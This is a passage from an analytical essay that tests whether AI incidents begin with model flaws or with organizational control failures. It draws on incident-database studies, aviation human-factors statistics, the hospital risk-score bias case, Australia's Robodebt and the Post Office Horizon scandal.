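*Whose Risks Count?* suggests the opposite. Of the 1,894 incidents in its breakdown by layer, 1,107 (58%) arose from the system's capabilities, 472 (25%) from human interaction and 315 (17%) from systemic effects. Its sample covers only companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and five of them (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents. It excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok, as well as any scam whose tool nobody could trace to a registered company. Tesla crashes and errors in Google's products will be more prominent in such a sample than anonymous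 deepfakes.

Among the generative AI incidents, for example, leaving out the 198 cases of malicious use would reduce the sample from 499 to 301. Failures of development and evaluation could then make up as much as 39% of the sample instead of 24%, even if coders judged the remaining incidents the same way. Anyone who claims that AI harm "usually" starts in the model therefore needs to say whether the total includes deliberate misuse.

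### Losses and hazards in 100 incidents

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute examined AIID incidents in terms of control. They selected 100 CSET-annotated incidents in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so, and identified 7 recurring losses and 14 hazards.

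The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These came mainly from vehicles and other mobile systems, and a common cause was that the system failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. These systems commonly caused the losses by imposing sanctions or withholding benefits.

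Walsh and Schulker conclude that none of these losses and hazards is specific to AI. People crashed cars and wrongly refused benefits long before anyone automated driving or benefits decisions, so existing safety methods should be of some use. But the finding is weaker evidence against the cascade than it first appears, because analysts using Leveson's method are supposed to describe hazards without naming a component or a cause. If they do, the hazards they list will not be specific to AI, even if a model error caused every incident.

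Walsh and Schulker add that the unsafe control actions and scenarios behind the hazards may be specific to AI. A comparison of the two accounts would need that level of detail, with dates, for all 100 incidents, because the list of losses and hazards doesn't show which failure came first or whether it made another more likely. CSET also selected the incidents, so the sample probably contains few without a direct link between an AI system and harm.

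### Can press reports show that controls were missing?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) conclude in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* that in more than 93% of 480 incidents, the organizations involved lacked basic governance beforehand: monitoring systems, response plans, accountability structures and communication protocols. This is the most striking statistic in favour of the control account. If it were right, organizational failure would come before the harm almost every time.

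They started with 1,365 AIID records, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. Software then searched the reports for keywords and other details related to nine provisions in the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary US framework. For instance, words about remediation counted as evidence of a response to risk.

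The headline number does not match the study's table, which gives between 90.6% and 92.7% for the four elements. The average reaches 93.3% only if it includes two more rows, which show that 99.6% of incidents had no evidence of a data protection impact assessment and that outsiders detected 95.0% of incidents. This discrepancy is small, but the meaning of "absent" is a much larger problem.

News reports seldom describe a company's monitoring system, especially if it worked as intended until the day of the incident. Suppose that 60% of the organizations had monitoring and that reporters mentioned it in 15% of those cases. A perfect keyword search would then find evidence of monitoring in 9% of incidents. The study found it in 9.4%, so its result is compatible with both widespread monitoring and almost none. Popchanovska and colleagues make the same point about AIAAIC, which they call "not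 a census" of the fixes that organizations make privately.

Mumtaz and colleagues recognize that missing evidence differs from a missing safeguard. They classify 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR as having insufficient evidence. Yet their table of governance gaps lists impact assessments as 99.6% "absent". That percentage also appears to include the 261 incidents to which the GDPR did not apply. Two assessments among all 480 incidents would leave 99.6% without one, while one assessment among the 219 would leave 99.5%.

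Timing is another difficulty. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so a company whose chatbot caused harm in 2021 could not have broken the Act's monitoring rules.

The software rated 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that well-run organizations may be better at both detection and compliance. A more basic problem is that their coding of the rule uses the detection method as an input. An incident detected by internal monitoring is by definition evidence of internal monitoring, so much of the gap would appear even if the two groups were equally well run.

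The study shows that the public record rarely documents these safeguards. To learn how often they were really missing, researchers could pick 50 of the 480 incidents at random, ask the organizations or regulators for documents from before each incident, and compare those documents with the keyword results. Researchers would then need the same information from similar deployments that caused no harm.

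### How aviation researchers tested links between levels

Aviation researchers have tested statistically whether failures at one level accompany failures at the next. They used Shappell and Wiegmann's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which divides its four levels into 18 categories: 3 for organizational influences, 4 for unsafe supervision, 7 for preconditions such as fatigue or poor teamwork, and 4 for unsafe acts by the crew.

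Li, Harris and Yu (2008), in *Routes to failure*, applied the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to 41 civil aviation accidents and serious incidents in Taiwan. Two specialists read each official investigation report separately, marked every category as present or absent, then met to resolve disagreements. They found failures in the crew's actions in 35 cases and organizational failures in 28. Each case had about eight failures on average.

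Of the 68 possible pairs of categories at neighbouring levels, 16 showed a statistically significant link. Poor organizational processes were linked to all four kinds of supervisory failure. Inadequate supervision was linked to poor teamwork in the cockpit, which was linked to bad decisions, errors of skill and rule-breaking. Li, Harris and Yu infer that management failures spread down to the pilots, and recommend spending on organizational processes first.

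An invented example shows what their three statistics measure. Imagine 100 incidents with chatbots at benefits agencies.

| | Staff did not check answers | Staff checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agency skipped the test before launch | 36 | 14 |
| Agency ran the test | 15 | 35 |

The chi-square test measures how far these counts depart from those expected if testing and checking were unrelated. The result is 17.6, and a value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

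Goodman and Kruskal's lambda measures how much one fact helps to predict the other. Without knowing whether an agency ran the test, the best guess is always that staff did not check, which is wrong 49 times. Knowing whether it ran the test reduces the errors to 14 + 15 = 29. Lambda is the fraction of errors removed, (49 − 29) / 49 = 0.41.

The odds ratio is (36 × 35) / (14 × 15) = 6. Unchecked answers occur in 72% of cases with a skipped test and 30% of the others, so they are 2.4 times as likely after a skipped test, not six times. Li, Harris and Yu describe an odds ratio of about ten as "ten times more likely", which overstates the effect when a failure is common.

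None of these statistics can establish which failure caused the other. Li, Harris and Yu prefer lambda because it has a direction, but in the example it is 0.41 when predicting checking from testing and 0.42 when predicting testing from checking. Chi-square and the odds ratio are the same in both directions. Their causal direction comes from the theory behind HFACS, in which lower levels cannot harm higher ones. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy*, which applied lambda to hospital reports, interprets a significant link more modestly, as meaning that knowing the remote factor makes the nearer one easier to predict. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* ran its models both from the organization down and from the error up, which at least avoids assuming a single direction.

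Small samples are also a problem. With 41 accidents and a significance threshold of one in a thousand, two categories need a correlation of about 0.51 to pass, so the test misses weaker links and probably overstates the ones it finds. This may help explain why poor teamwork appeared to multiply the odds of some crew errors by 30 to 40.

The coders also influence the result. One who believes that bad management causes bad flying may look harder for either after finding the other. Agreement between the coders, measured by kappa, was above 0.40 for only half of the categories, although kappa can be misleadingly low for rare ones. The links resembled those that Li and Harris had found in 523 air force accidents, but the same two analysts had coded those accidents, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier one. In *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation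 safety management*, more experienced and less experienced people produced different sets of significant links.

### What an AI version would need

An AI version of HFACS would first need categories for the model itself, such as wrong output, biased output and unsafe action, because HFACS has only a general category for the technological environment. Coders would also need separate labels for "checked and absent" and "unknown", because HFACS records both as absent. This distinction matters more for a 600-word news story than for an official crash investigation.

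Different people should code different levels. One group could read only the evidence about the model and another only the evidence about the organization, without seeing each other's results. A coder's theory about how the levels connect could not then create a link between the results, though the original reporter's theory might still influence both.

The analysis should include pairs of non-adjacent levels, since the simple cascade predicts that a model flaw affects the organization only through the individual. With four levels and four categories at each, there are 96 pairs of categories at different levels. Testing them all would require a significance threshold of about 0.0005 for each pair. Suppose one failure is present in half of the incidents and raises the rate of another from 20% to 43%, an odds ratio of 3. A researcher would need roughly 290 incidents with good evidence at both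 levels to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. If only a third of incidents had such evidence, the researcher would need to start with about 870.

Researchers would then need dates to establish the order of the failures. China Airlines flight CI-611 broke up in the air, and investigators traced the accident to a repair 22 years earlier that had not followed the manual. A list of failures by level would not show that gap. For AI incidents, researchers could count which came first in every case with dated failures in both the model and the organization. If the model failed first in 40 of 60 such cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation, whereas an even split would count against a fixed order.

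Finally, the test needs data from ordinary use. Li, Harris and Yu acknowledge that nobody knows how often the same failures occur on flights that land safely. Airlines partly fill this gap by sometimes having trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights. In one set of observations, one or both pilots missed more than half of the errors. A benefits agency could similarly check a random sample of its chatbot's conversations each month and follow each wrong answer to see whether a caseworker caught it. That would measure transmission directly, including errors that never became incidents.

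No published study appears to have done this for AI. The table shows how far existing studies have tested each part of the claim.

| Study | Origin in the model | Fixed order of levels | Transmission to the next level | Dependence on the model flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, 200 random incidents | Mixed: AI failure in 44.5% | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach: the method presupposes a link to the AI system |
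| Li and colleagues, 499 generative AI incidents | Contradicts for most incidents, but coded the nearest cause | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Supports in a few court cases |
| Velázquez and colleagues, 639 incidents | Contradicts for most incidents | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach |
| *Whose Risks Count?*, 1,894 incidents | Supports weakly: 58%, but coded the first harm | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach |
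| Walsh and Schulker, 100 incidents | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach |
| Mumtaz and colleagues, 480 incidents | Cannot reach: would contradict if the missing safeguards were confirmed | Cannot reach | Cannot reach | Cannot reach |
| Li, Harris and Yu, 41 aviation accidents | Does not apply | Assumes the opposite order, from the organization down | Supports a link between neighbouring levels, but not its direction | Cannot reach |

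## Trace one incident with both models

Large samples contain too little detail about any one incident to compare how the two accounts apply to the same facts. Incident 124 in the AIID, in which a health care algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients, has enough detail. Researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, and Walsh and Schulker later applied CAST to the case. Few AI incidents have such good records, so this case can show how each account leads to a verdict, but not how often either is right.

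### What the algorithm did

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

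The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. It did not use their race. The hospital used the prediction as a risk score. Its system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

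The score predicted cost well but measured illness badly. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, mistrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

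The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict. When they trained their own models, the top group was 14.1% Black with a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% Black with one that predicted chronic conditions.

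The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then changed the target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on existing data, and the paper mentions using a better target in practice only as a goal.

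### The cascade, link by link

In the cascade account, the algorithm underrated Black patients' needs, doctors relied on its scores, the hospital gave places to healthier white patients, and the health system became less fair. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Score → doctors' decisions | The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, close to the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores | Records of why doctors chose as they did, or whom they would have chosen without the score |
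| Doctors' decisions → enrolment | Enrolment largely reflected how doctors responded to the scores | The separate effect of eligibility rules and other administrative factors |
| Enrolment → patients' health | Experts widely consider such programmes effective | A comparison between patients who missed out and similar patients who got a place |
| Hospital → health system | The manufacturer found the same bias in national data | Evidence that health inequality grew as a result |

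The link between enrolment and health is the weakest. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures within the same year, which would have distorted their comparison. Patients may still have benefited later, or too few may have enrolled for the benefit to show up in averages. But nobody has documented an injury to a patient who missed out.

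The order of events also doesn't fit a simple cascade. Unequal access to care had lowered Black patients' costs before anyone trained the algorithm on those costs, so an institutional weakness helped produce the biased scores. Above the 97th percentile, the software put patients forward without a doctor's input, so this step skipped the individual level.

The incident date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* could mislead a coder. It is given as 24 October 2019, when news of the study came out, but the hospital data end in 2015. On 25 October, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm. They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The letter counts as a response rather than as damage to an institution.

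### The CAST analysis

Walsh and Schulker published their analysis as a slide presentation, which shows how CAST can help people learn from AI incidents. They did not set out to compare it with a cascade. Their starting point has three parts:

- Loss: death or injury.
- Hazard: the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the programme.
- Safety constraint: the system must enrol high-risk patients.

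The analysis infers the loss, so it has the same gap as the cascade account. The constraint is also too strict, because the programme has limited places and some high-risk patients could miss out even if the scores measured need perfectly. Requiring that equally sick patients have an equal chance of a place would fit the evidence better.

In Walsh and Schulker's control structure, engineers train the algorithm on past insurance claims and administrators approve or reject it. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol them. The next step is to determine what each of these four controllers contributed.

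| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box, and they had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Chose cost as the stand-in | They knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure and got no feedback |
| Algorithm | Did not assign some patients with complex needs to the programme | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
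| Doctors | Did not assign those patients either | The model made automatic assignments, and doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

Three of these reasons fit poorly with the original study. First, assignment was less automatic than the slides suggest. About 3% of observations lie above the 97th percentile cut-off, but only 1.3% of all observations were of enrolled patients, so more than half of the group above the cut-off must have gone without a place. Second, the data show that doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias, but not that they had a similar bias of their own. Third, a better measure was probably available, since the manufacturer built one from its existing data after the researchers pointed out the problem.

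The slides mention no interviews or internal documents, so the reasons are best read as hypotheses. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes similar knowledge gaps among data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians, but only as possible causes.

Walsh and Schulker's point about missing feedback has better support. They argue that doctors, administrators and engineers lacked information about how the model performed in use, and propose tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. Breaking that number down by race and score could have exposed the disparity years earlier. They also found that the algorithm had a lot of authority over decisions. Administrators and doctors did not know how it assigned scores, although they had knowledge that could have improved the algorithm.

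Their analysis ends with four recommendations:

1. Include medical experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
2. Predict something other than cost, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish anonymized results of the algorithm's decisions.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the algorithm and doctors, for example by using the algorithm to audit doctors' decisions.

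### Comparing the accounts on the same facts

The best evidence for the control account is that the algorithm predicted cost accurately. UnitedHealth said that predicting cost was "what it was designed to do". Brian Powers, one of the researchers who exposed the bias, agreed that it did this very well, according to a trade report on Medicare Agent News (2019). He saw the problem in how organizations used cost as a stand-in for need.

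A more accurate cost forecast would not have solved that problem and might have made it worse. The researchers' cost model, tailored to this hospital's patients, selected a top group that was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial algorithm. The figures come from different subsets of the data, so the comparison is rough. Still, the case resembles the chemical reactor accident, where more reliable components would not have helped.

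A defender of the cascade can reply that predicting the wrong thing is a serious model flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target perhaps "the single most important decision" in developing a prediction algorithm. The 84% reduction came from changing the target alone, with the same patients, inputs and training process. No hospital had to retrain its doctors or reorganize its management. This is good evidence for the dependence part of the cascade claim, at least for the scores.

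It does not count against the control account, however, because Walsh and Schulker also recommend changing the target. Since the same fix follows from both accounts, it can't show which is right. An experiment could test which account is right by giving some hospitals scores based on the new target, and others the old scores with a yearly report on how sick patients of each race are at a given score. It would measure who gets a place.

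The new target may also leave part of the problem unsolved. Milliman, a firm with its own risk-scoring models, points out that insurance claims may not record a condition if the patient could not get care for it. A model trained to predict diagnoses would then still underestimate the health risks of people who rarely see a doctor. Improving their access to care would address this, but neither the manufacturer nor a single hospital could do that alone.

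Walsh and Schulker's own slides include a chain of events in which some groups use too little medical care, the algorithm underpredicts their needs, and they miss out on benefits. So both accounts have one event leading to another, but they differ on whether the chain starts in the model and whether the model is the best place to break it.

### Where the model ends

The disagreement is about whether "the model" includes the target that its developers chose. AI fairness researchers have argued about this boundary for years. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that come from separating technology from its social context. Course slides on the paper define one of them, the framing trap, as a failure to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. The same slides describe a narrower "algorithmic frame"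 that covers how developers represent and label data, so even this frame includes the choice of cost as a label.

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, place the choice of cost in the wider process of developing a product. The people who fund and manage a product decide which variables matter, whom it is for and whether to use machine learning at all, based on their own, often unstated, theories of what causes the problem. From this perspective, choosing cost was an organizational decision that the program then carried out.

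The table shows how the boundary changes the result for the origin part of the cascade claim.

| What counts as the model | What it should do | First failure | Origin in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained program | Predict cost | Treating cost as need, if that counts as a failure | No |
| The program and its target | Find the patients with the greatest needs | Scores that understate Black patients' needs | Yes |
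| The program, its target and the hospital's cut-offs | Give places to the right patients | Selection of healthier white patients | Yes, but the model now includes part of the organization |

The table leaves out unequal access to care, which existed before the algorithm. If coders count that as the first failure, the incident contradicts the claim about origin wherever they draw the boundary. They could instead treat it as a standing condition and start with the first failure specific to this algorithm, but they have to use the same approach for every incident.

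Such choices can enter a database without anyone noticing. The AIID entry includes labels that software assigned using a scheme from MIT. These labels list the main cause as "AI" and the timing as "Post-deployment", although the developer chose the target before deployment. A researcher who counted these labels would record the incident as having begun in the model.

To prevent this, a study could fix four rules before coding:

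- The model consists of the trained program and the target it predicts. Cut-offs, staff instructions and the way people use the score belong to the organization.
- The model has a flaw if it does not do what the developer's documents told buyers it would do, using only documents from before the incident.
- The decision to choose a target gets its own row at the organization level. It counts as a failure only if it broke a standard that applied at the time.
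- If the documents are missing or contradict one another, coders enter "unknown" for the model, and the study reports its results both with and without a model flaw in those cases.

Under the third rule, choosing to predict cost was probably not a failure, because it seems to have broken no standard. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

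The second rule is harder to apply here. UnitedHealth said the product was designed to predict cost, while Obermeyer and colleagues say the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. If the manufacturer promised buyers a measure of need in the documents, the model failed first and the incident supports the claim about origin. If it promised only a cost forecast, its product had no flaw, and coders would have to ask whether the hospital broke any standard by using cost as a measure of need. If the hospital broke none, the harm arose without any failed component, as the control account predicts. Without those documents, coders should enter "unknown".

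Martin and colleagues also describe a boundary check from system dynamics, a method for modelling feedback over time. Modellers list what they have left out and ask whether any of it affects the result. The hospital's cut-offs affect who got a place, so a study explaining that outcome needs to give them a row of their own. A study explaining only why the scores were biased could leave them out.

The study should also show how much its results depend on the choice of boundary. If 40 of 100 incidents began in the model under every plausible boundary and another 25 did so only under some, the study should report that 40% to 65% of incidents began in the model.

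### What each account would have recommended

A cascade analysis would recommend choosing a new target, checking the scores against patients' actual illnesses before release, and having a doctor review each selection. The CAST analysis also includes the new target and a possible change to the doctors' role, and it adds wider participation in design and regular feedback.

| Recommendation | Account | Evidence from this case |
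|---|---|---|
| Change the target | Both | 84% less excess illness at the same score, on past data |
| Check scores against illness before release | Cascade | The researchers' analysis shows that such a check can find the bias |
| Change how doctors and the algorithm share decisions | Both | Doctors' existing role made little difference, and simulations of other selection rules did better |
| Publish results regularly | Control | One outside study led the manufacturer to test a new target |
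| Involve medical experts and diverse panels | Control | No test |

The evidence on doctors weakens Optum's defence. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because the cost score was only one of many factors in choosing patients, and the most important was the doctor's expertise. But the Black share of enrolled patients was less than one percentage point higher than it would have been if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and the difference was not statistically significant.

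Other arrangements might work better. In one simulation, the hospital kept the original cost scores but filled the places at each score level with the patients predicted to be in the worst health. The enrolled group would have been 26.9% Black, compared with 29.2% if the hospital had used predicted health alone. Walsh and Schulker warn that giving doctors more control would help only if the doctors do not share the algorithm's bias. *Implementing a hybrid approach to select patients for care management*, which studied clinical review of computer-generated patient lists, likewise concludes that clinicians need training and monitoring to avoid unintentional bias.

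Nobody has properly tested regular feedback, but this case is encouraging. The manufacturer had the data to find the bias itself, and after outsiders showed it their results, it confirmed the problem and began work on a new target. We don't know whether a routine annual report would have had the same effect as a study in *Science*.

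## Examine public systems where official inquiries reached the institution

The hospital case did not establish which failure came first, because the record lacks the documents that would settle it. Official inquiries can demand such documents. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a programme for recovering welfare payments, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses before reporting in 2023. In Britain, the High Court and later a public inquiry examined Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose errors helped convict hundreds of innocent people.

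Neither Robodebt nor Horizon used machine learning. Robodebt relied on simple division, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software, although *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists it among "AI system failures" alongside *Mata v. Avianca*. The two cases are therefore useful for testing how automated errors spread, but not how AI models fail. Recent chatbot and agent incidents are better evidence of model failure.

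Robodebt shows how much the usual sources miss, since anyone who coded the case in 2021 would have had little evidence about what senior officials knew. The AI Incident Database includes a 2021 news story about a settlement with the victims, in which a politician calls a royal commission "inevitable". Even the victims' lawyers lacked important evidence then. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia notes that the Commission uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the lawsuit. They supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of about A$112 million from the first settlement.

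### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office held only the total each employer had reported and a period of employment, which was often the whole financial year. Robodebt spread the total evenly over that period. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, and the person did not explain the difference, the system raised a debt.

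Dana is an invented claimant under a simplified set of benefit rules. She works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns A$1,600 in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the remaining 13 and correctly reports that she has no other income. Under the rules, she can earn up to A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces her benefit by 50 cents.

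| While Dana is on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$20,800 / 26 = A$800 |
| Benefit she should lose per fortnight | A$0 | (A$800 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$325 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,225 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring Dana's debt to A$4,647.50. Another claimant might have the same job but draw benefits during the 13 fortnights when he is working, and hide his pay. He would owe A$6,500, but averaging would give A$4,225 for him too. Better software could not have distinguished the two cases, because an annual total does not show when someone earned the money. An expert who reported to the Commission writes on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

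### Who chose averaging, and who could have stopped it

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, outlined the scheme's main features in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation.

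The Royal Commission's report (2023) traces what happened to this warning. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March, they had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no change was needed. The proposal left out averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who put the proposal forward, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

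Inquiries can establish what a document contained more firmly than what somebody intended. The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, to Australia's anti-corruption body. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of them, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three. It was answering a narrower question than the Royal Commission, so both sets of findings can be right, but a coder should record a document's date and content separately from any judgment about motives.

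The scheme also removed most of the human checks. Staff used to pick about 20,000 files a year in which tax data and declared income differed most. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

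Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Even so, from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Robodebt only partly fits the control account's prediction that warnings get lost. The national body for welfare charities explained the problem with averaging to the responsible minister in December 2016, and newspapers published many reports of false debts around that time. The people in charge had the warning and the means to respond, but they defended the scheme. The scheme was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

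Other warnings failed to stop the practice, in ways we would expect from the control account. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018, a law firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who reported in 2017 that the system's rules matched the legislation. Ministers cited that report against their critics for years.

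The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, more than it had hoped to save.

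### Coding Robodebt

The case contradicts the claim that incidents start with model flaws. Under the coding rules proposed for the hospital algorithm, the decision to use averaging was an organizational failure because it broke the law. Government lawyers had raised this problem before the software existed.

The case also contradicts the claim about order, because institutions failed both before and after the software produced false debts. A department failed first, and Cabinet then approved a proposal that misdescribed the scheme. After the software produced the false debts, the Ombudsman and the tribunal system failed to stop the scheme.

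Transmission from the software to individuals was strong. The government recovered money from 88% of the people it had wrongly charged, though only 43% of the total amount, as calculated from the totals. The data are unusually good because the state recorded every debt, including those that nobody contested. But they do not measure how many people believed the system, because the government could deduct money from benefits and seize tax refunds even when a claimant knew the debt was false.

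Dependence is harder to code. The software had ordinary bugs, such as deleting income that people had declared or counting earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. Fixing these bugs would not have changed Dana's debt of A$4,225. But the scale of the harm did depend on automation. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, even if every review had ended in a debt.

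### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon fits the cascade better. The Post Office introduced the system in 1999 to handle its branches' accounts. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were responsible for any losses. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) explains that this included losses caused by errors in a system they did not control. When a bug made money appear to be missing, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay it and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. City AM's *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable* reports more than 900 prosecutions based on Horizon's output between 1999 and 2015.

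Baber, King and colleagues (2025), in *What can the Post Office 'Horizon' scandal teach about Artificial Intelligence deployment?*, used evidence and newspaper reports to draw AcciMaps of individual cases. An AcciMap arranges the causes of an accident by level, from equipment up to government, and shows the links between them. Besides severe technical faults, they identify confirmation bias in the Post Office's decisions to prosecute and a legal assumption that computers are correct unless someone proves otherwise. The common problem across the cases was that Horizon was a "black box" to everyone involved, though in different ways.

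*Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that staff at the Post Office and at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, knew of dozens of serious defects as early as 1999 to 2001. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough*, the Post Office denied the errors existed and told each subpostmaster who complained that nobody else had. The table arranges this evidence by level.

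| Level | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Law and courts | Courts presumed that Horizon's figures were reliable |
| Post Office | Managers dismissed complaints and prosecuted instead of investigating |
| Supplier | Fujitsu put fast deployment ahead of quality checks |
| Branches | Subpostmasters had to cover losses they could not explain |
| Software | Bugs produced accounting errors |

The legal presumption did the most harm where the two sides had unequal access to evidence. A subpostmaster had to give the court some reason to doubt the computer, but the Post Office controlled the log of known errors and concealed its contents. Subpostmasters made progress only when they sued as a group, pooling their money and evidence. In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" in its earlier form (quoted in Bentham's Gaze, *What went wrong with Horizon*, 2021).

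Such a presumption can be dangerous even when the software is fairly reliable. Suppose that in a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches, a bug creates a false shortfall in one branch in 200 each year, and someone steals from one in 500. Investigators would see 50 false shortfalls and 20 thefts. The software worked in 99.5% of branches, yet it caused 71% of the shortfalls. A court that starts by assuming the computer was right would be wrong about most of these defendants.

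The claim that Horizon's first failure lay in the software has real support, because the bugs came before the false shortfalls, which came before the prosecutions. But the bugs were no surprise. Computer Weekly's coverage of the public inquiry describes 1999 trials after which subpostmasters warned that "a tragedy was not far away". If releasing the system in that state broke the standards of the time, the organizations failed before the first false shortfall in a branch, though some of the bugs would still be older than the decision to release it.

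The order of the levels matches the cascade except at the individual level, because many subpostmasters suspected Horizon from the start and said so. The error spread from the software to the Post Office despite their objections.

The case supports transmission, since false figures became evidence in court, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many false shortfalls the Post Office noticed and corrected. It also supports dependence, because an accurate system would not have shown money missing when none was. But the convictions required the Post Office's decision to prosecute and judges who accepted the figures as well. Removing any one of these three causes would have prevented many of the convictions.

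Unlike the court in *Mata v. Avianca*, the English courts were damaged as institutions, because they relied on false evidence and convicted innocent people. But they also helped cause the damage, since the presumption they applied did not come from Horizon. City AM reports that the presumption is now under review.

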